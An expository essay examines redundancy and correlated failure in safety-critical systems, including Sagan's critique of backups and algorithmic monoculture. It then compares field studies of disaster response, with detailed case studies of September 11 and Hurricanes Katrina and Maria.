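Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used the history of US nuclear weapons, which should have favored the Berkeley group because the country had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. But he found a long series of close calls in the archives. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland. Part of its mission was to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell an attack from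 a technical fault if the radar went silent. If the bomber had hit the base, the crash could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft meant to back it up.

Sagan concluded that the record fit Perrow's theory better, though his critics could answer that no catastrophe had happened. Neither theory predicts how many accidents should occur, so a history of many close calls and no disaster doesn't refute either one. The close calls do count against the belief that the absence of a disaster proves a system safe.

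In a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan described three ways in which adding backups can reduce safety. The backup may fail from the same cause as the original, or even damage it. People may become less careful because they expect someone else to catch the error. And managers may take bigger risks because they feel protected. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, some of those involved felt safer because each rocket joint had a second rubber seal behind the first, but the cold that morning stiffened both seals.

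Beyond a certain number, adding backups can make total failure more likely. If the generators in the earlier example have no shared causes of failure, but each has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a fire that destroys the others, the chance of losing all power is about 10,100 in a million with one generator, 300 with two, 301 with three and 400 with four. Aviation Week warned in 1964 that careless use of redundant parts could make equipment less reliable. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* later raised Sagan's objection when NBIM, which manages Norway's oil fund, was adding redundant parts to its organization to reduce errors.

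The slackening that worried Sagan also affects whole agencies. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier theorists had assumed an agency behaves the same way however many others do its job. In his mathematical model, agencies choose their own policy or level of effort. Adding a second agency can help a government whose goals differ from those of its agencies. But if one agency already roughly shares the government's goals, adding others can lead each to leave the work to the rest, and together they may achieve less than one would alone.

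### Where redundancy works

Redundancy protects against some shocks. The attacks of September 11, 2001, destroyed much of the internet's equipment in lower Manhattan, including an exchange that carried 70% of transatlantic traffic. Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2023) report in *Modeling social resilience* that this caused only minor disruption and that global routing was back to normal within hours. They credit the network's spare links and its ability to reroute traffic. The surviving links were protected by their distance from the attacks, but distance would not have protected them from an error in software that every router ran.

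Landau's arithmetic is therefore sound for faults that strike one place or one part at a time. Perrow and Sagan are more convincing about systems whose backups connect to what they protect. The Berkeley studies suggest that people can monitor such connections, but only with training and staffing that few ordinary utilities fund. The theorists disagree about how far an organization can keep its backups independent, year after year, while under pressure to save money.

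Whether backups will fail independently is hard to check from outside. Downer (2009), in *When failure is an option*, examined how aviation regulators use redundancy to judge safety. Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, so assessors test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole aircraft. Downer argued that this reasoning gives imperfect predictions of how redundancy works in practice. A calculated risk of one in a billion is only as reliable as the assumption that the parts fail independently, which tests of single parts don't check.

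When a water utility buys a second AI model to check the first, both may misread the same rare event if they were trained on the same records. The night operator may stop looking at the gauges, and the manager may decide that two models make the manual crew unnecessary. If the models disagree at night, somebody has to decide which one is right. The second model could still be worth buying, provided the utility keeps the crew and tests both models together on cases the first gets wrong.

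### What diversity costs

Using different systems can keep one flaw from disabling all of them, but it makes them harder to maintain. A utility with three makes of pump controller needs three stocks of spare parts, three training courses and three sets of security updates, and its technicians will know each make less well than they would know a single one. Crews from the next city may not be able to repair any of them, so although diversity makes it more likely that a neighbor is still working, it also makes mutual aid harder.

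The beta-factor formula gives a rough test of whether diversifying backups is worthwhile. With three copies and a β of a few percent or more, the chance that all three fail is close to β × p, where p is each system's chance of failure. Diversity lowers β, but it also raises p if it stretches the staff. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.05 achieves nothing if p doubles from 1% to 2%, since the product is one in a thousand both times. A large utility can probably diversify without doubling p. For a small one, a simple manual fallback may be an easier way to diversify. A hand-turned valve, for example, has no software to update, though it needs staff who have operated it recently.

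Buying from different companies doesn't guarantee a lower β either, because their products may run in the same data center or on the same underlying model.

### Algorithmic monoculture

AI researchers usually call this problem monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. Computer security researchers used the comparison well before AI researchers did. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, turned it into a mathematical model that started a line of research on AI. They found that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong with it.

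In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

If the algorithm were only as accurate as a human, the firm that chose second would do better with its own evaluator. A fresh opinion is worth more, on average, than the second name on a list whose first name has gone. Now let the algorithm improve until a firm whose rival uses it no longer minds which method it uses itself. At that point the two firms together can expect

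- U_H + U_AH if both use the algorithm
- U_H + U_HH if both use human evaluators

Here U_H is the expected value of the first firm's hire when it uses a human evaluator. U_AH is the expected value of the second firm's hire when it uses its own human evaluator after a rival has chosen with the algorithm, and U_HH is the same value after a rival has chosen with a human. U_HH is larger because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. If the algorithm becomes very slightly better still, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, and together they will hire worse people than they did before it existed. The result holds if the second firm does better with an independent evaluator's first choice than with the second choice of the algorithm its rival used, and if it does better when its rival is less accurate.

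Water utilities don't compete for the same candidates, so this mechanism applies to them only in part. It could matter in an emergency if ten cities' models all recommended the same generator supplier. Each city can still make a sensible choice that leaves the group worse off, because no single city has a reason to pay for independence that would benefit its neighbors.

Later, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether shared algorithms lead every employer or lender to reject the same people. Other papers found similar losses where candidates also choose among firms and where companies compete with rival prediction models. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm picks the advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half what the best possible arrangement would give. This holds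 for any number of firms and sources of advice.

The proof compares the firms' actual choices with that best arrangement. If at least half of that arrangement's value lies in candidates whom some other firm has already hired, that value is not lost. Otherwise, more than half lies in candidates who are still available, and firms could get at least that much by switching their source of advice. Since they chose not to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

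Kleinberg and colleagues call this limit reassuring, which is true for hiring but much less so for infrastructure. They add up the value of each hire, but the harm from water outages can't be added up the same way, because ten cities that lose water at once are worse off than ten that lose it on different days. The limit also requires the advice to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. If advice can violate this condition without restriction, the possible loss has no upper limit. The model that misreads falling reservoirs in a cold snap would violate it for all ten cities at once.

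## Field studies of organizations in disasters

According to polycentric theory, local staff will act on what they know in a breakdown, and neighbors will help. Since the 1950s, disaster sociologists have tested such predictions by going to the scenes of floods, earthquakes and explosions and recording what people and organizations did.

### How the researchers work

The best-known group studying organizations in disasters is the Disaster Research Center. Three sociologists, Enrico Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas, founded it at Ohio State University in 1963, and it moved to the University of Delaware in 1985. *The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware* (Cox, Kendra and colleagues, 2019) traces the center's origin to the Cuban missile crisis. US officials expected widespread panic after a nuclear attack, and the Office of Civil Defense paid the sociologists to find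 out how people behaved in peacetime disasters.

The Center's researchers follow the news and leave as soon as a disaster happens. Five of them reached Alaska a day after the 1964 earthquake, and the team had made five visits to Anchorage by August 1965. They interview people, sit in on meetings, and collect minutes, maps and memos that might otherwise be thrown away. Speed matters because people's memories and views of a disaster change each day, as *Collecting and communicating perishable data in a post-disaster context* explains. The Center has made about 700 such trips, and its archive holds more than 125,000 items. In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf could draw on more than 750 hours of observation by a team that arrived within two days of the attacks of September 11, 2001.

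Field studies are good at showing the order of events, who made which decision and where people departed from the plan, but much worse at showing how often something happens. Researchers go to disasters that make the news, and they risk survivor bias because a volunteer group that gave up after three hours may leave no trace. They can also seldom compare a town with a similar one that faced the same shock with different organizations. Tierney (1993), in *Disaster Preparedness and Response*, regrets that Americans did much of the published work in American settings. The National Academies' *Facing Hazards and Disasters* (2006), a review of the field, relies mainly on research into natural disasters and less on research into technological ones.

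### Four kinds of organized response

In 1968 Dynes and Quarantelli sorted the groups that respond to a disaster by whether their tasks are old or new to them and whether their structure (who belongs to the group and who answers to whom) is old or new.

| Type | Tasks | Structure | Example | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Old | Old | New York City Fire Department, September 11 | Too much work, and losses among its own staff |
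| Expanding | Old | New | American Red Cross, September 11 | Newcomers outnumber those who know the rules |
| Extending | New | Old | Circle Line, a sightseeing boat company, September 11 | No place in the official plan |
| Emergent | New | New | Volunteers at a California fire, 1970 | Nobody knows the group or whether to trust it |

On September 11, 2001, the fire department did its usual work under its usual officers, but it lost 343 members, including senior commanders. The Red Cross has a small permanent staff and takes on many volunteers in a disaster, so it can struggle to control who acts in its name. Kendra and Wachtendorf watched chiropractors get into restricted areas by befriending Red Cross workers, then treat people there. Circle Line moved about 30,000 people on six boats. Its crews knew how to load passengers and cross the harbor, but a company manager said nobody had coordinated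 the effort.

The California group began when local authorities could not keep up with registering evacuees and asked the community for help. An officer of a women's club and her husband volunteered, then recruited a friend to share the supervision. Soon the group had a stockroom, a medical post with two nurses, a telephone desk, and a service that brought firefighters food and clean clothes. The combination was new, although each job was familiar to somebody. The sociologist Thomas Forrest, who studied the group, later argued that emergent groups last only if other organizations accept them and they can handle the requests that follow.

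The typology also applies to the water utility whose staff no longer know the valves. It is formally an established organization, but its night shift would have the problems of an extending one.

### Panic and looting

Sociologists usually reserve "panic" for flight in which people think only of saving themselves, and they have found it rare. SSRC's *Strength of a City*, on the World Trade Center attack, reports that people leaving the towers supported one another even under extreme threat. Many had learned from the 1993 bombing of the same buildings, and their employers had trained them. Disaster survivors often say they panicked, but many mean that they were frightened, and they describe sensible things they did next.

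Fires with blocked exits are the most likely exception to the rule that people seldom panic in disasters. Quarantelli argued in the 1950s that people flee in panic when they believe they can still get out but the way is closing. In 1977 a fire at a nightclub in Southgate, Kentucky, killed 165 people. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements to police and found little ruthless competition even there. The statements came only from survivors, though, and some of those who died had been in the worst of the crush.

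*Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971) was written to correct popular myths about disasters. In their work on looting, Quarantelli and Dynes compared disasters with the American riots of the 1960s. During the riots, local people looted openly, in groups, and with some approval from their neighbors, whereas after natural disasters the few looters acted in secret and met with strong disapproval. Cox and colleagues report that even in Hurricane Katrina, which one news report compared to Baghdad, acts of help far outnumbered antisocial ones. Because so many people were helping, this finding doesn't rule out a good deal of theft.

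Some cases do not fit this pattern. After Hurricane Hugo struck the Caribbean island of St. Croix in 1989, residents looted shops openly and on a large scale. Quarantelli studied the episode and linked it to sharp inequality, high everyday crime and a police force that had stopped working. Crowds also emptied stores in Concepción, Chile, after the 2010 earthquake. Looting therefore seems to depend on conditions before the disaster and on whether the police keep working. In a long payments failure, people might also take food they would have paid for if they could.

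### When officials fear the public

Officials who expect panic or looting can do harm by acting on that belief. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess distinguished among leaders who fear public panic, leaders who cause panic, and leaders who panic themselves. Other writers use "elite panic" for all three. After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, the mayor authorized police and soldiers to kill anyone they found looting. During Hurricane Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans moved police from search and rescue to stopping looters.

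Clarke and Chess called their argument conceptual and did not test how common such behavior is. A mayor with evidence of looting on the scale seen in St. Croix would have good reason to send police. Assuming the worst without evidence is a mistake, particularly when the response diverts rescuers or delays a warning. A utility manager who expected panic might wait too long to tell residents that a failed control system had made their water unsafe.

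### Convergence and improvisation

People, supplies and messages flow toward a disaster, often in larger amounts than anyone there can use. Sociologists call this convergence. In New York, officials turned bicycle couriers away from other work, so the couriers delivered food along the security perimeter. Some people came hoping to exploit the disaster. Kendra and Wachtendorf found that even well-meaning volunteers sometimes irritated emergency managers, who had to keep a dangerous site safe and did not know who the newcomers were.

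Most improvisation consists of people doing what they already know how to do, but for someone else, in another place or without one of the usual rules. The harbor pilots' boat refueled fire trucks. Coast Guard inspectors, who normally enforce passenger limits, got permission to decide when boats could exceed them. Kendra and Wachtendorf point out that the inspectors had to avoid both overloading boats and leaving behind people who could have escaped. State environmental officers relaxed the penalties for trucks that carried debris without tarpaulins, because some of the debris was hot enough to set a tarpaulin on fire.

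Improvisation can also defeat a rule that still has a purpose. One supervisor of repair crews had about 20 access badges but needed more workers than that. After the first 20 went in, one came out with all the badges and used them to bring in another 19. This sped up the repairs, but nobody checking badges could know who was inside.

These studies mostly cover disasters in which people can reach the site and many of them can do the work needed. If a software fault stopped the pumps in ten cities, volunteers could carry bottled water to residents, but very few could repair the software.

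### New York after September 11

New York City's Office of Emergency Management ran an emergency operations center at 7 World Trade Center where representatives of many agencies could share information and agree on what to do. Staff had to leave it on the morning of the September 11 attacks, and the building collapsed late that afternoon. The office worked from a series of temporary sites and a communications van before it settled at Pier 92, a cruise-ship terminal where it had planned to hold a bioterrorism exercise on September 12. Within days, staff had equipped the pier with computers, fax machines, desks and carpet.

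The rebuilt center could do some things the old one could not. City specialists, students, professors and employees of the mapping company ESRI ran a much larger mapping operation than before, with a desk where responders ordered maps. The office also brought in E-Team, software for tracking requests and deliveries that it had only recently decided to adopt. Most people at the pier had never used it. One logistics officer complained that the middle of an emergency was a bad time for new software, although it did reduce duplicate deliveries. By the time an airliner crashed in the city that November, the staff knew the system well enough to manage the response with it.

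People who had fled south from the towers were stuck at the water's edge because the authorities had closed the bridges, tunnels and subways. Ferries that had just dropped off commuters turned around to take people out. A ferry operator quoted in Professional Mariner's *A shining light in our darkest hour* said that nobody was in charge yet, so his company "just went ahead and did it". The Coast Guard called for all available boats at 10:45 a.m. By then, according to Mulvaney's 2026 account of the boatlift, vessels had been carrying people for close to two hours.

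Roughly 800 mariners on at least 150 vessels took part in the boat evacuation of Lower Manhattan on September 11, 2001. Estimates of how many people they moved range from 300,000 (South Street Seaport Museum) to 500,000 (Coast Guard). The University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* (2016) puts the duration at nine hours. Crew members spray-painted destinations such as "Hoboken" on signs so passengers knew where each boat was going.

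Lieutenant Michael Day of the Coast Guard became the main coordinator of the boat evacuation. He told the U.S. Coast Guard's oral history program that the service had no plan for evacuating Lower Manhattan by water. The Maritime Executive's *Remembering 9/11* describes how he sent people with handheld radios to the piers and asked boats to gather off Governors Island and wait for assignments. He worked from the harbor pilots' boat and took the pilots' advice. *American Dunkirk*, Kendra and Wachtendorf's book on the evacuation, recounts that when someone objected that refueling at the site required a permit, Day cited a "hierarchy of laws doctrine" that he had just made up (excerpted in Power & Motoryacht, 2021). Day also asked himself whether he could go on television and defend slowing the evacuation because of a rule that made no sense that day.

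The operations center's organization survived the attacks, although they destroyed its building, mapping equipment and stock of visitor badges. Its people still knew which agencies to call and what each could do, partly because they had practiced together in many drills. Kendra and Wachtendorf describe the agencies re-creating their relationships every day in a city where the streets and facilities they relied on had changed. Boat captains in the harbor had no comparable drill, but they knew the piers, the currents and often one another. There were partial plans for a ferry accident and for a tall-ships festival the year before, but most boat operators had never heard of them.

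Kendra and Wachtendorf conclude that planning and improvisation support each other, since people improvise with skills and contacts they built up earlier. New York's circumstances were unusually favorable, with clear weather, undamaged boats, and an empty pier ready for use. Companies outside the disaster area could supply computers and specialists at once. The 100 people interviewed for *American Dunkirk* had all taken part, so the book gives little sense of how many boat owners stayed away. If a shared software fault had also disabled the suppliers' systems, the staff's relationships would have survived, but the new center would have had far less equipment and outside help.

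### Command or coordination

Tierney contrasts two approaches to disaster planning. The command-and-control model treats a disaster like a military operation. It assumes that residents will be helpless, that outside agencies must take over, and that ideally one person should head a hierarchy of organizations. The other, which she calls the "emergent human resources" or "problem-solving" model, assumes that even badly hit communities keep much of their capacity, so planners should strengthen existing groups and let people solve problems where they arise. Tierney writes that researchers generally find the command model unrealistic. Kendra likewise says of the boat evacuation that "a lot of disaster management can't be commanded or controlled".

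There is also a good case for command. After California's 1970 fire season, agencies that had struggled to work together developed the Incident Command System, which gives them common terms and a clear chain of responsibility. The federal government later made it part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS). Buck, Trainor and Aguirre's *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006) found that it worked best among responders who had trained together and knew one another, and less well with volunteers and unfamiliar organizations.

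Independent bodies can also waste time arguing with each other. In New York, the health department wanted equipment right away to wash contaminated trucks, while the design and construction department wanted to plan a heated version for winter. Weeks after the attacks, the two even argued over what "shall" meant in the regulations.

The boat evacuation supports a combination of the two approaches. Crews began without orders, and the Coast Guard then directed traffic, passed on information and relaxed rules without running each boat. This resembles the moderately tight core and looser periphery that elite incident commanders favored. But nobody tried central command, so the case cannot show whether it would have done worse. Boats also suit independent action because a late ferry does not stop the others. Perrow calls such systems loosely coupled, which the generators on a power grid are not.

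Cox and colleagues distinguish a disaster from a catastrophe, in which many local officials cannot do their usual jobs and neighboring communities are also in trouble. They conclude that officials need even more flexible and decentralized methods in a catastrophe. But help also has to come from farther away than local agreements provide for, and somebody has to decide which places get it first.

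## Hurricanes Katrina and Maria: organizations compared

Hurricane Katrina was a catastrophe in this sense, because it overwhelmed local officials and their neighbors at the same time. It reached Louisiana on August 29, 2005, and affected nearly 93,000 square miles, according to *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), a review that President George W. Bush ordered. Levees failed, and water covered about 80% of New Orleans. More than 1,300 people died. The mayor's office moved into a hotel and for nearly two days could not reliably reach anyone outside the hotel.

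The organizations that responded faced the same storm, but they had different jobs, and the water reached some depots and not others.

### Five organizations in one storm

The table compares the Coast Guard, the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Walmart, and the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, through which states lend one another staff. Two of its main sources are studies by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress: *Coast Guard* (2006) and *Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2007). The others are *Search and Rescue*, a chapter of a 2006 Senate committee report, and Horwitz's *Making Hurricane Response More Effective* (2008).

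| Organization | Who could act without asking | What was in place beforehand | Communications | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | Crews at the scene, within their legal authority | Aircraft, boats and commanders just outside the storm's path | Local helicopter radio worked, but only about 40% of pilots' calls to base got through | 24,135 rescues and 9,409 hospital evacuations |
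| Wildlife and Fisheries | The department, as the state's lead agency for search and rescue | About 200 boats | Command posts lost radio contact with boats and sent runners | About 21,000 rescues, together with out-of-state teams |
| FEMA | Officials who largely waited for state requests | Five rescue teams, 140 miles or more from the coast | Mobile units, but too few | More than 6,500 rescues, and supplies that fell short |
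| Walmart | Store managers | 45 trucks at one Mississippi distribution center, plus generators, dry ice and water | Satellite phones, after local lines and the inventory system failed | Almost 2,500 truckloads by September 16 |
| Interstate compact | Each state, once another had asked for help | No stock of its own | Weak systems for tracking requests and people | About 66,000 people, for Katrina and Hurricane Rita |

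The Coast Guard moved its district headquarters from New Orleans to St. Louis before Katrina and evacuated its crews' families. About nine hours after landfall, with winds still above 50 miles an hour, a helicopter crew lowered a swimmer through tree limbs to reach a baby, her mother and her grandmother. Three hours later, 29 Coast Guard helicopters were working over New Orleans. A junior pilot on her way to inspect environmental damage noticed that helicopter crews could not communicate with hospitals or landing areas, so she changed her mission and used her plane to relay messages. The Coast Guard's legal authority to rescue people is always in force, so it did not have to wait for a presidential declaration.

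Wildlife and Fisheries launched 60 boats by 4 p.m. on the day of landfall. One officer steered while another held a flashlight, and they followed the shouting. Staff eventually restored contact between boats and command posts with walkie-talkies from a sporting-goods store.

FEMA had less excuse for being surprised, because officials in an earlier planning exercise, Hurricane Pam, had estimated that a similar storm would require 20,000 rescues by boat. Yet most of FEMA's teams had trained for collapsed buildings, and those that reached New Orleans brought no boats and started work on Tuesday morning, a day after the others. FEMA's lead official in Louisiana said the state had not asked for more teams before landfall. FEMA (2005) counted 38 teams sent for Katrina, the largest such deployment in US history, but it activated most of them after the city had flooded.

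The same kind of team did well in Mississippi, where the storm left debris two or three stories high. Gulfport's fire chief said that if everything had gone as well as those teams' work, FEMA would deserve an Academy Award. This suggests that FEMA's trouble in New Orleans came partly from equipment unsuited to the flood, not only from its management.

Placing equipment nearby did not always help either. The Louisiana National Guard kept most of its boats and high-water trucks at Jackson Barracks, one of the lowest points in New Orleans. The barracks flooded, and many of the boats and trucks were useless on the first day.

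Walmart's chief executive told managers they would have to make decisions above their level. In Waveland, Mississippi, an assistant manager who could not reach her superiors drove a bulldozer through her ruined store, collected whatever was still dry and gave it away in the parking lot. She also broke into the store's pharmacy to supply a hospital. At the peak of the storm, 126 Walmart stores were closed, but ten days later only 15 were still closed.

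The interstate compact is an agreement between states, and in 2007 it had one full-time paid employee. New York had used it to borrow 26 people after the attacks of September 11. In 2005 it handled about 66,000 people, and Washington Technology's *Emergency management needs synchronicity* (2006) puts the value of the aid it distributed that year at $840 million. By September 10, 2005, people sent through the compact made up more than half of all out-of-state personnel. But some help arrived days late while officials worked out what the requests meant. Louisiana officials also planned to borrow California's flood-rescue teams through the compact, but learned around the day of landfall that California had never joined. FEMA brought in eight of those teams under separate contracts.

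### How many people the Coast Guard saved

According to GAO's summary, the Coast Guard saved more than 33,500 of an estimated 60,000 stranded people. Other accounts, including Horwitz's, put the number at about 24,000 because they leave out hospital evacuations. The 24,135 rescues by boat and helicopter and the 9,409 hospital evacuations total 33,544. The lower figure is a better measure of what the Coast Guard did itself because several agencies shared the hospital work, although moving a patient out of a flooded hospital can also save a life.

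The figure of 60,000 is less certain. GAO uses it in one place for the number of people who needed rescue and in another for the number all agencies rescued. The totals in *Search and Rescue* for the Coast Guard, the state, FEMA, the National Guard and the regular military add up to more than 72,000, even without local police and firefighters. Agencies probably counted some people twice, for instance when a boat left a family on a highway overpass and a helicopter later picked them up. Saying that the Coast Guard rescued the most people of any organization is therefore safer than giving its exact share.

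### Explaining the Coast Guard's success

GAO cautioned that "precisely identifying why" the Coast Guard responded so well might be difficult, but it pointed to standard training and maintenance, hurricane plans that units practiced every year, and principles that let crews act on their own initiative. Because training and maintenance were standard, a pilot from Florida, a copilot from Alabama and a rescue swimmer from Alaska could form a crew without having met, and mechanics from anywhere could repair the aircraft.

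The caution is justified because GAO's evidence came largely from interviews with Coast Guard officials and from the service's own documents, so its explanation is close to the one the Coast Guard would give. GAO also did not look for an agency with the same principles and training that had done badly. The accounts differ even on small points. Coast Guard after-action reports said that the mobile communications units had not met the need, while officials in the affected district called them useful.

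Standardization helped because the storm did not damage identical aircraft elsewhere, but a faulty software update to every helicopter of that type would have left none to send.

### Horwitz's argument about incentives and discretion

The economist Steven Horwitz argued more generally that organizations need both a reason to help and the local knowledge to do it well. A retailer has a reason because it will need customers when it returns. Government officials, in his account, get more blame for visible mistakes, such as food that spoils in a warehouse, than for help that comes too late, so they wait. Store managers and boat crews know things that headquarters does not, and giving them discretion lets the organization use that knowledge. Horwitz therefore ranked private, decentralized Walmart first, the public but decentralized Coast Guard second, and public, centralized FEMA last.

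His publisher, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, generally favors market solutions. One of his recommendations was to give the private sector as much freedom as possible in disaster relief. The publisher's outlook does not make him wrong, but his evidence on Walmart relies on the company's own fact sheet, remarks by its executives and praise from local officials.

Several events fit his argument. Aaron Broussard, president of Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, said FEMA had turned back three Walmart trailers of water. On the Thursday after landfall, FEMA stopped its search teams in New Orleans for a day because of reported violence. None of the other rescuers who spoke to the Senate committee said they would have stopped, although the committee accepted that the need for security might have been real.

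The argument about profit is much weaker than the one about discretion. The Coast Guard and Wildlife and Fisheries had no profits to protect, yet together they carried out most of the rescues. Horwitz attributes the Coast Guard's success to its decentralization, so profit adds little to the explanation. His comparison also lacks a centralized private company, so readers cannot tell whether Walmart did well because it was private or because its managers could make their own decisions.

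Discretion was also not enough without equipment. New Orleans firefighters knew the city better than any outsider, but their department owned no boats suited to the flooded streets, after mayors had refused its requests for nearly a decade. Firefighters and police officers had to hot-wire other people's boats. They used their local knowledge, as polycentric theory predicts, but much more slowly than they could have with boats of their own.

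The Coast Guard is a hierarchical federal service with ranks, inspections, a national fleet and thousands of people trained the same way. Its crews could improvise because headquarters had already decided so much. Walmart also combined discretion with central control. Before the storm reached the Gulf Coast, more than 50 people were staffing its emergency command center, following a procedure meant to keep the response uniform across the company.

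Retailers could also choose their tasks. Walmart delivered goods it already stocked, over roads its trucks could use, and reopened the stores it could repair. The 15 stores still closed after ten days had flooded or suffered severe structural damage, and the people near them probably needed help most. Nobody expected Walmart to lift patients from hospital roofs or to supply every town that asked. Horwitz conceded that the Coast Guard has a clearer mission than FEMA, but he thought this could not explain the depth of FEMA's failure. He may be right, since FEMA knew from the Pam exercise what kind of rescue New Orleans would need.

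In this comparison, the organizations that performed better let people at the scene decide, gave them suitable equipment and had practiced with them. The comparison gives no good reason to expect a private company to take over the duties of a public rescue service.

### Where dispersed authority failed

Rescuers in New Orleans had plenty of independence but coordinated poorly. The National Guard and the Coast Guard ran separate search command centers. Crews searched some areas without knowing whether anyone had already been there, and missed others. They were still finding stranded people 11 days after landfall. Officials tore maps out of telephone books for teams from other states. The military created its own search grid because its staff did not know that a national one existed.

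The worst failure came after the rescue, when boats and helicopters left people on highway overpasses in 98-degree heat with little shade. No agency had planned where people would go next, so they waited there for food, water and buses. Each crew made a sensible choice, because leaving a family on dry concrete let the crew go back for the next one, but together these choices created a new emergency as the overpasses filled with people who had no water. The White House review describes agencies that deployed on their own, duplicated work and sent conflicting reports to Washington.

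Nearby cities and counties could not give their usual mutual aid, so assistance had to come from other regions and the federal government.

The rules also did not cover search and rescue in a flooded city. The national search and rescue plan excluded responses to declared disasters, and the disaster plan dealt with searches in collapsed buildings. Vincent Ostrom's condition that independent centers share rules was therefore not met when hundreds of aircraft were flying over the city without normal air traffic control.

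Louise Comfort and Thomas Haase (2006) reconstructed the network of responders from newspaper reports and identified more than 500 organizations. Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public management, later argued that the network was too large and diffuse for its members to know who belonged to it or what each could do. Newspaper reports favor organizations that talk to reporters, but people interviewed by the Senate committee described the same confusion.

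Mississippi did better with many independent agencies. Its officials divided the coast into three search areas, used common maps, and mixed local people with outside specialists. Local crews knew how snakes and alligators behave after a storm, and the specialists had listening devices and fiber-optic cameras. The comparison is not quite fair to Louisiana, because pilots told GAO that Mississippi's police and fire services had survived in better shape. Still, Mississippi's search shows that many agencies can work together when they agree on who searches where.

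In New Orleans, coordination improved after September 7, when Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard set up a federal headquarters aboard a ship in the city. The White House credits Allen's appointment with energizing the whole federal response. But by then thousands more soldiers had arrived and rescuers had picked up most of the people on rooftops, so no one can separate the effect of unified command from the effect of those changes.

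Official accounts of Katrina conflict, so they need checking against one another. In *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*, the White House wrote that the Interior Department had repeatedly offered boats and other equipment, and that FEMA had no effective way to use them. An Interior official told the Senate committee that the department had sent its list of equipment to the White House, not FEMA, five days after landfall. The White House report did not set out to assess state and local responses, so it cannot settle how much of the blame belongs to each level of government.

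### Neighborhoods after the flood

Rescue took weeks, but rebuilding took years and depended on different organizations. In *Club Goods and Post-Disaster Community Return* (2009), Emily Chamlee-Wright and Virgil Storr studied the Vietnamese-American neighborhood around Mary Queen of Vietnam Church in eastern New Orleans. Most of its residents returned well before those of nearby areas. The church already ran services and language classes, and its pastor visited evacuees in other cities. He also collected the names of residents who planned to return, which helped persuade the power company that it would have customers.

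Residents of Broadmoor, another flooded neighborhood, organized after a planning map in early 2006 marked much of it as possible parkland. They surveyed their neighbors, wrote their own recovery plan and kept the neighborhood from becoming parkland. Both cases fit the idea that existing social ties help people recover. Statistical studies can test that idea across more cases.

Money and flood depth also mattered. Louisiana's Road Home program based many rebuilding grants on a house's pre-storm value when that was lower than the repair cost. Owners in poorer, mostly Black neighborhoods could therefore receive much less than owners of similar houses elsewhere. A neighborhood association could help members fill in the forms but could not cover the shortfall.

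### The power utility in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and knocked out power to the whole island. Two weeks earlier, Hurricane Irma had cut off power to about a million customers. The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), a public monopoly with about 1.5 million customers, had entered a form of bankruptcy that July with roughly $9 billion in debt. It had put off maintenance for years. Most of its power plants were in the south and most of the demand was in the north, so the island relied on long lines over the mountains. PREPA did not reconnect the last customers until August 2018, about 11 months after the storm.

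Mainland utilities usually lend one another crews after a hurricane, but PREPA did not ask for this help until late October. It first hired Whitefish Energy, a Montana company that had two full-time employees when Maria struck, under a contract worth up to $300 million. PREPA's director said that Whitefish, unlike another bidder, had not demanded a large payment in advance. PREPA canceled the contract after a public outcry. Mutual aid works best for an organization that can pay, house and direct the crews it borrows, and by the time of the storm PREPA could not easily do this.

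FEMA acknowledged in its 2018 after-action report that it had already sent much of the stock in its Puerto Rico warehouse to people hit by Irma when Maria struck. Supplies prepositioned for one storm have to be replaced before the next, and the two weeks between Irma and Maria were too short for that.

### How many people Maria killed

For months Hurricane Maria's official death toll was 64, because officials counted only deaths they had individually attributed to the storm. Few doctors had recorded on a death certificate that a patient died because a breathing machine lost power. Researchers instead estimated excess deaths, the number above what they would have expected without the hurricane.

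Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard (2018) compared registered deaths with those of earlier years. Nishant Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed households. The Puerto Rican government commissioned a third study from George Washington University, which published it in August 2018.

| Study | Method | Period | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | Monthly registered deaths against earlier years | Late 2017 | 1,139 |
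| George Washington University | Registered deaths, adjusted for age, sex, season and emigration | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 (95% interval 2,658 to 3,290) |
| Kishore and colleagues | Survey of 3,299 randomly chosen households | September 20 to December 31, 2017 | 4,645 (95% interval 793 to 8,498) |

The survey's range is wide because it recorded only 38 deaths after the storm in the households interviewed. These implied an annual death rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people, compared with 8.8 in the same months of 2016. Because the estimate multiplies this difference by the island's population, a few more or fewer deaths in the sample would change it by thousands. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, a form of survivor bias. When Kishore and colleagues adjusted for this, their estimate rose to more than 5,000.

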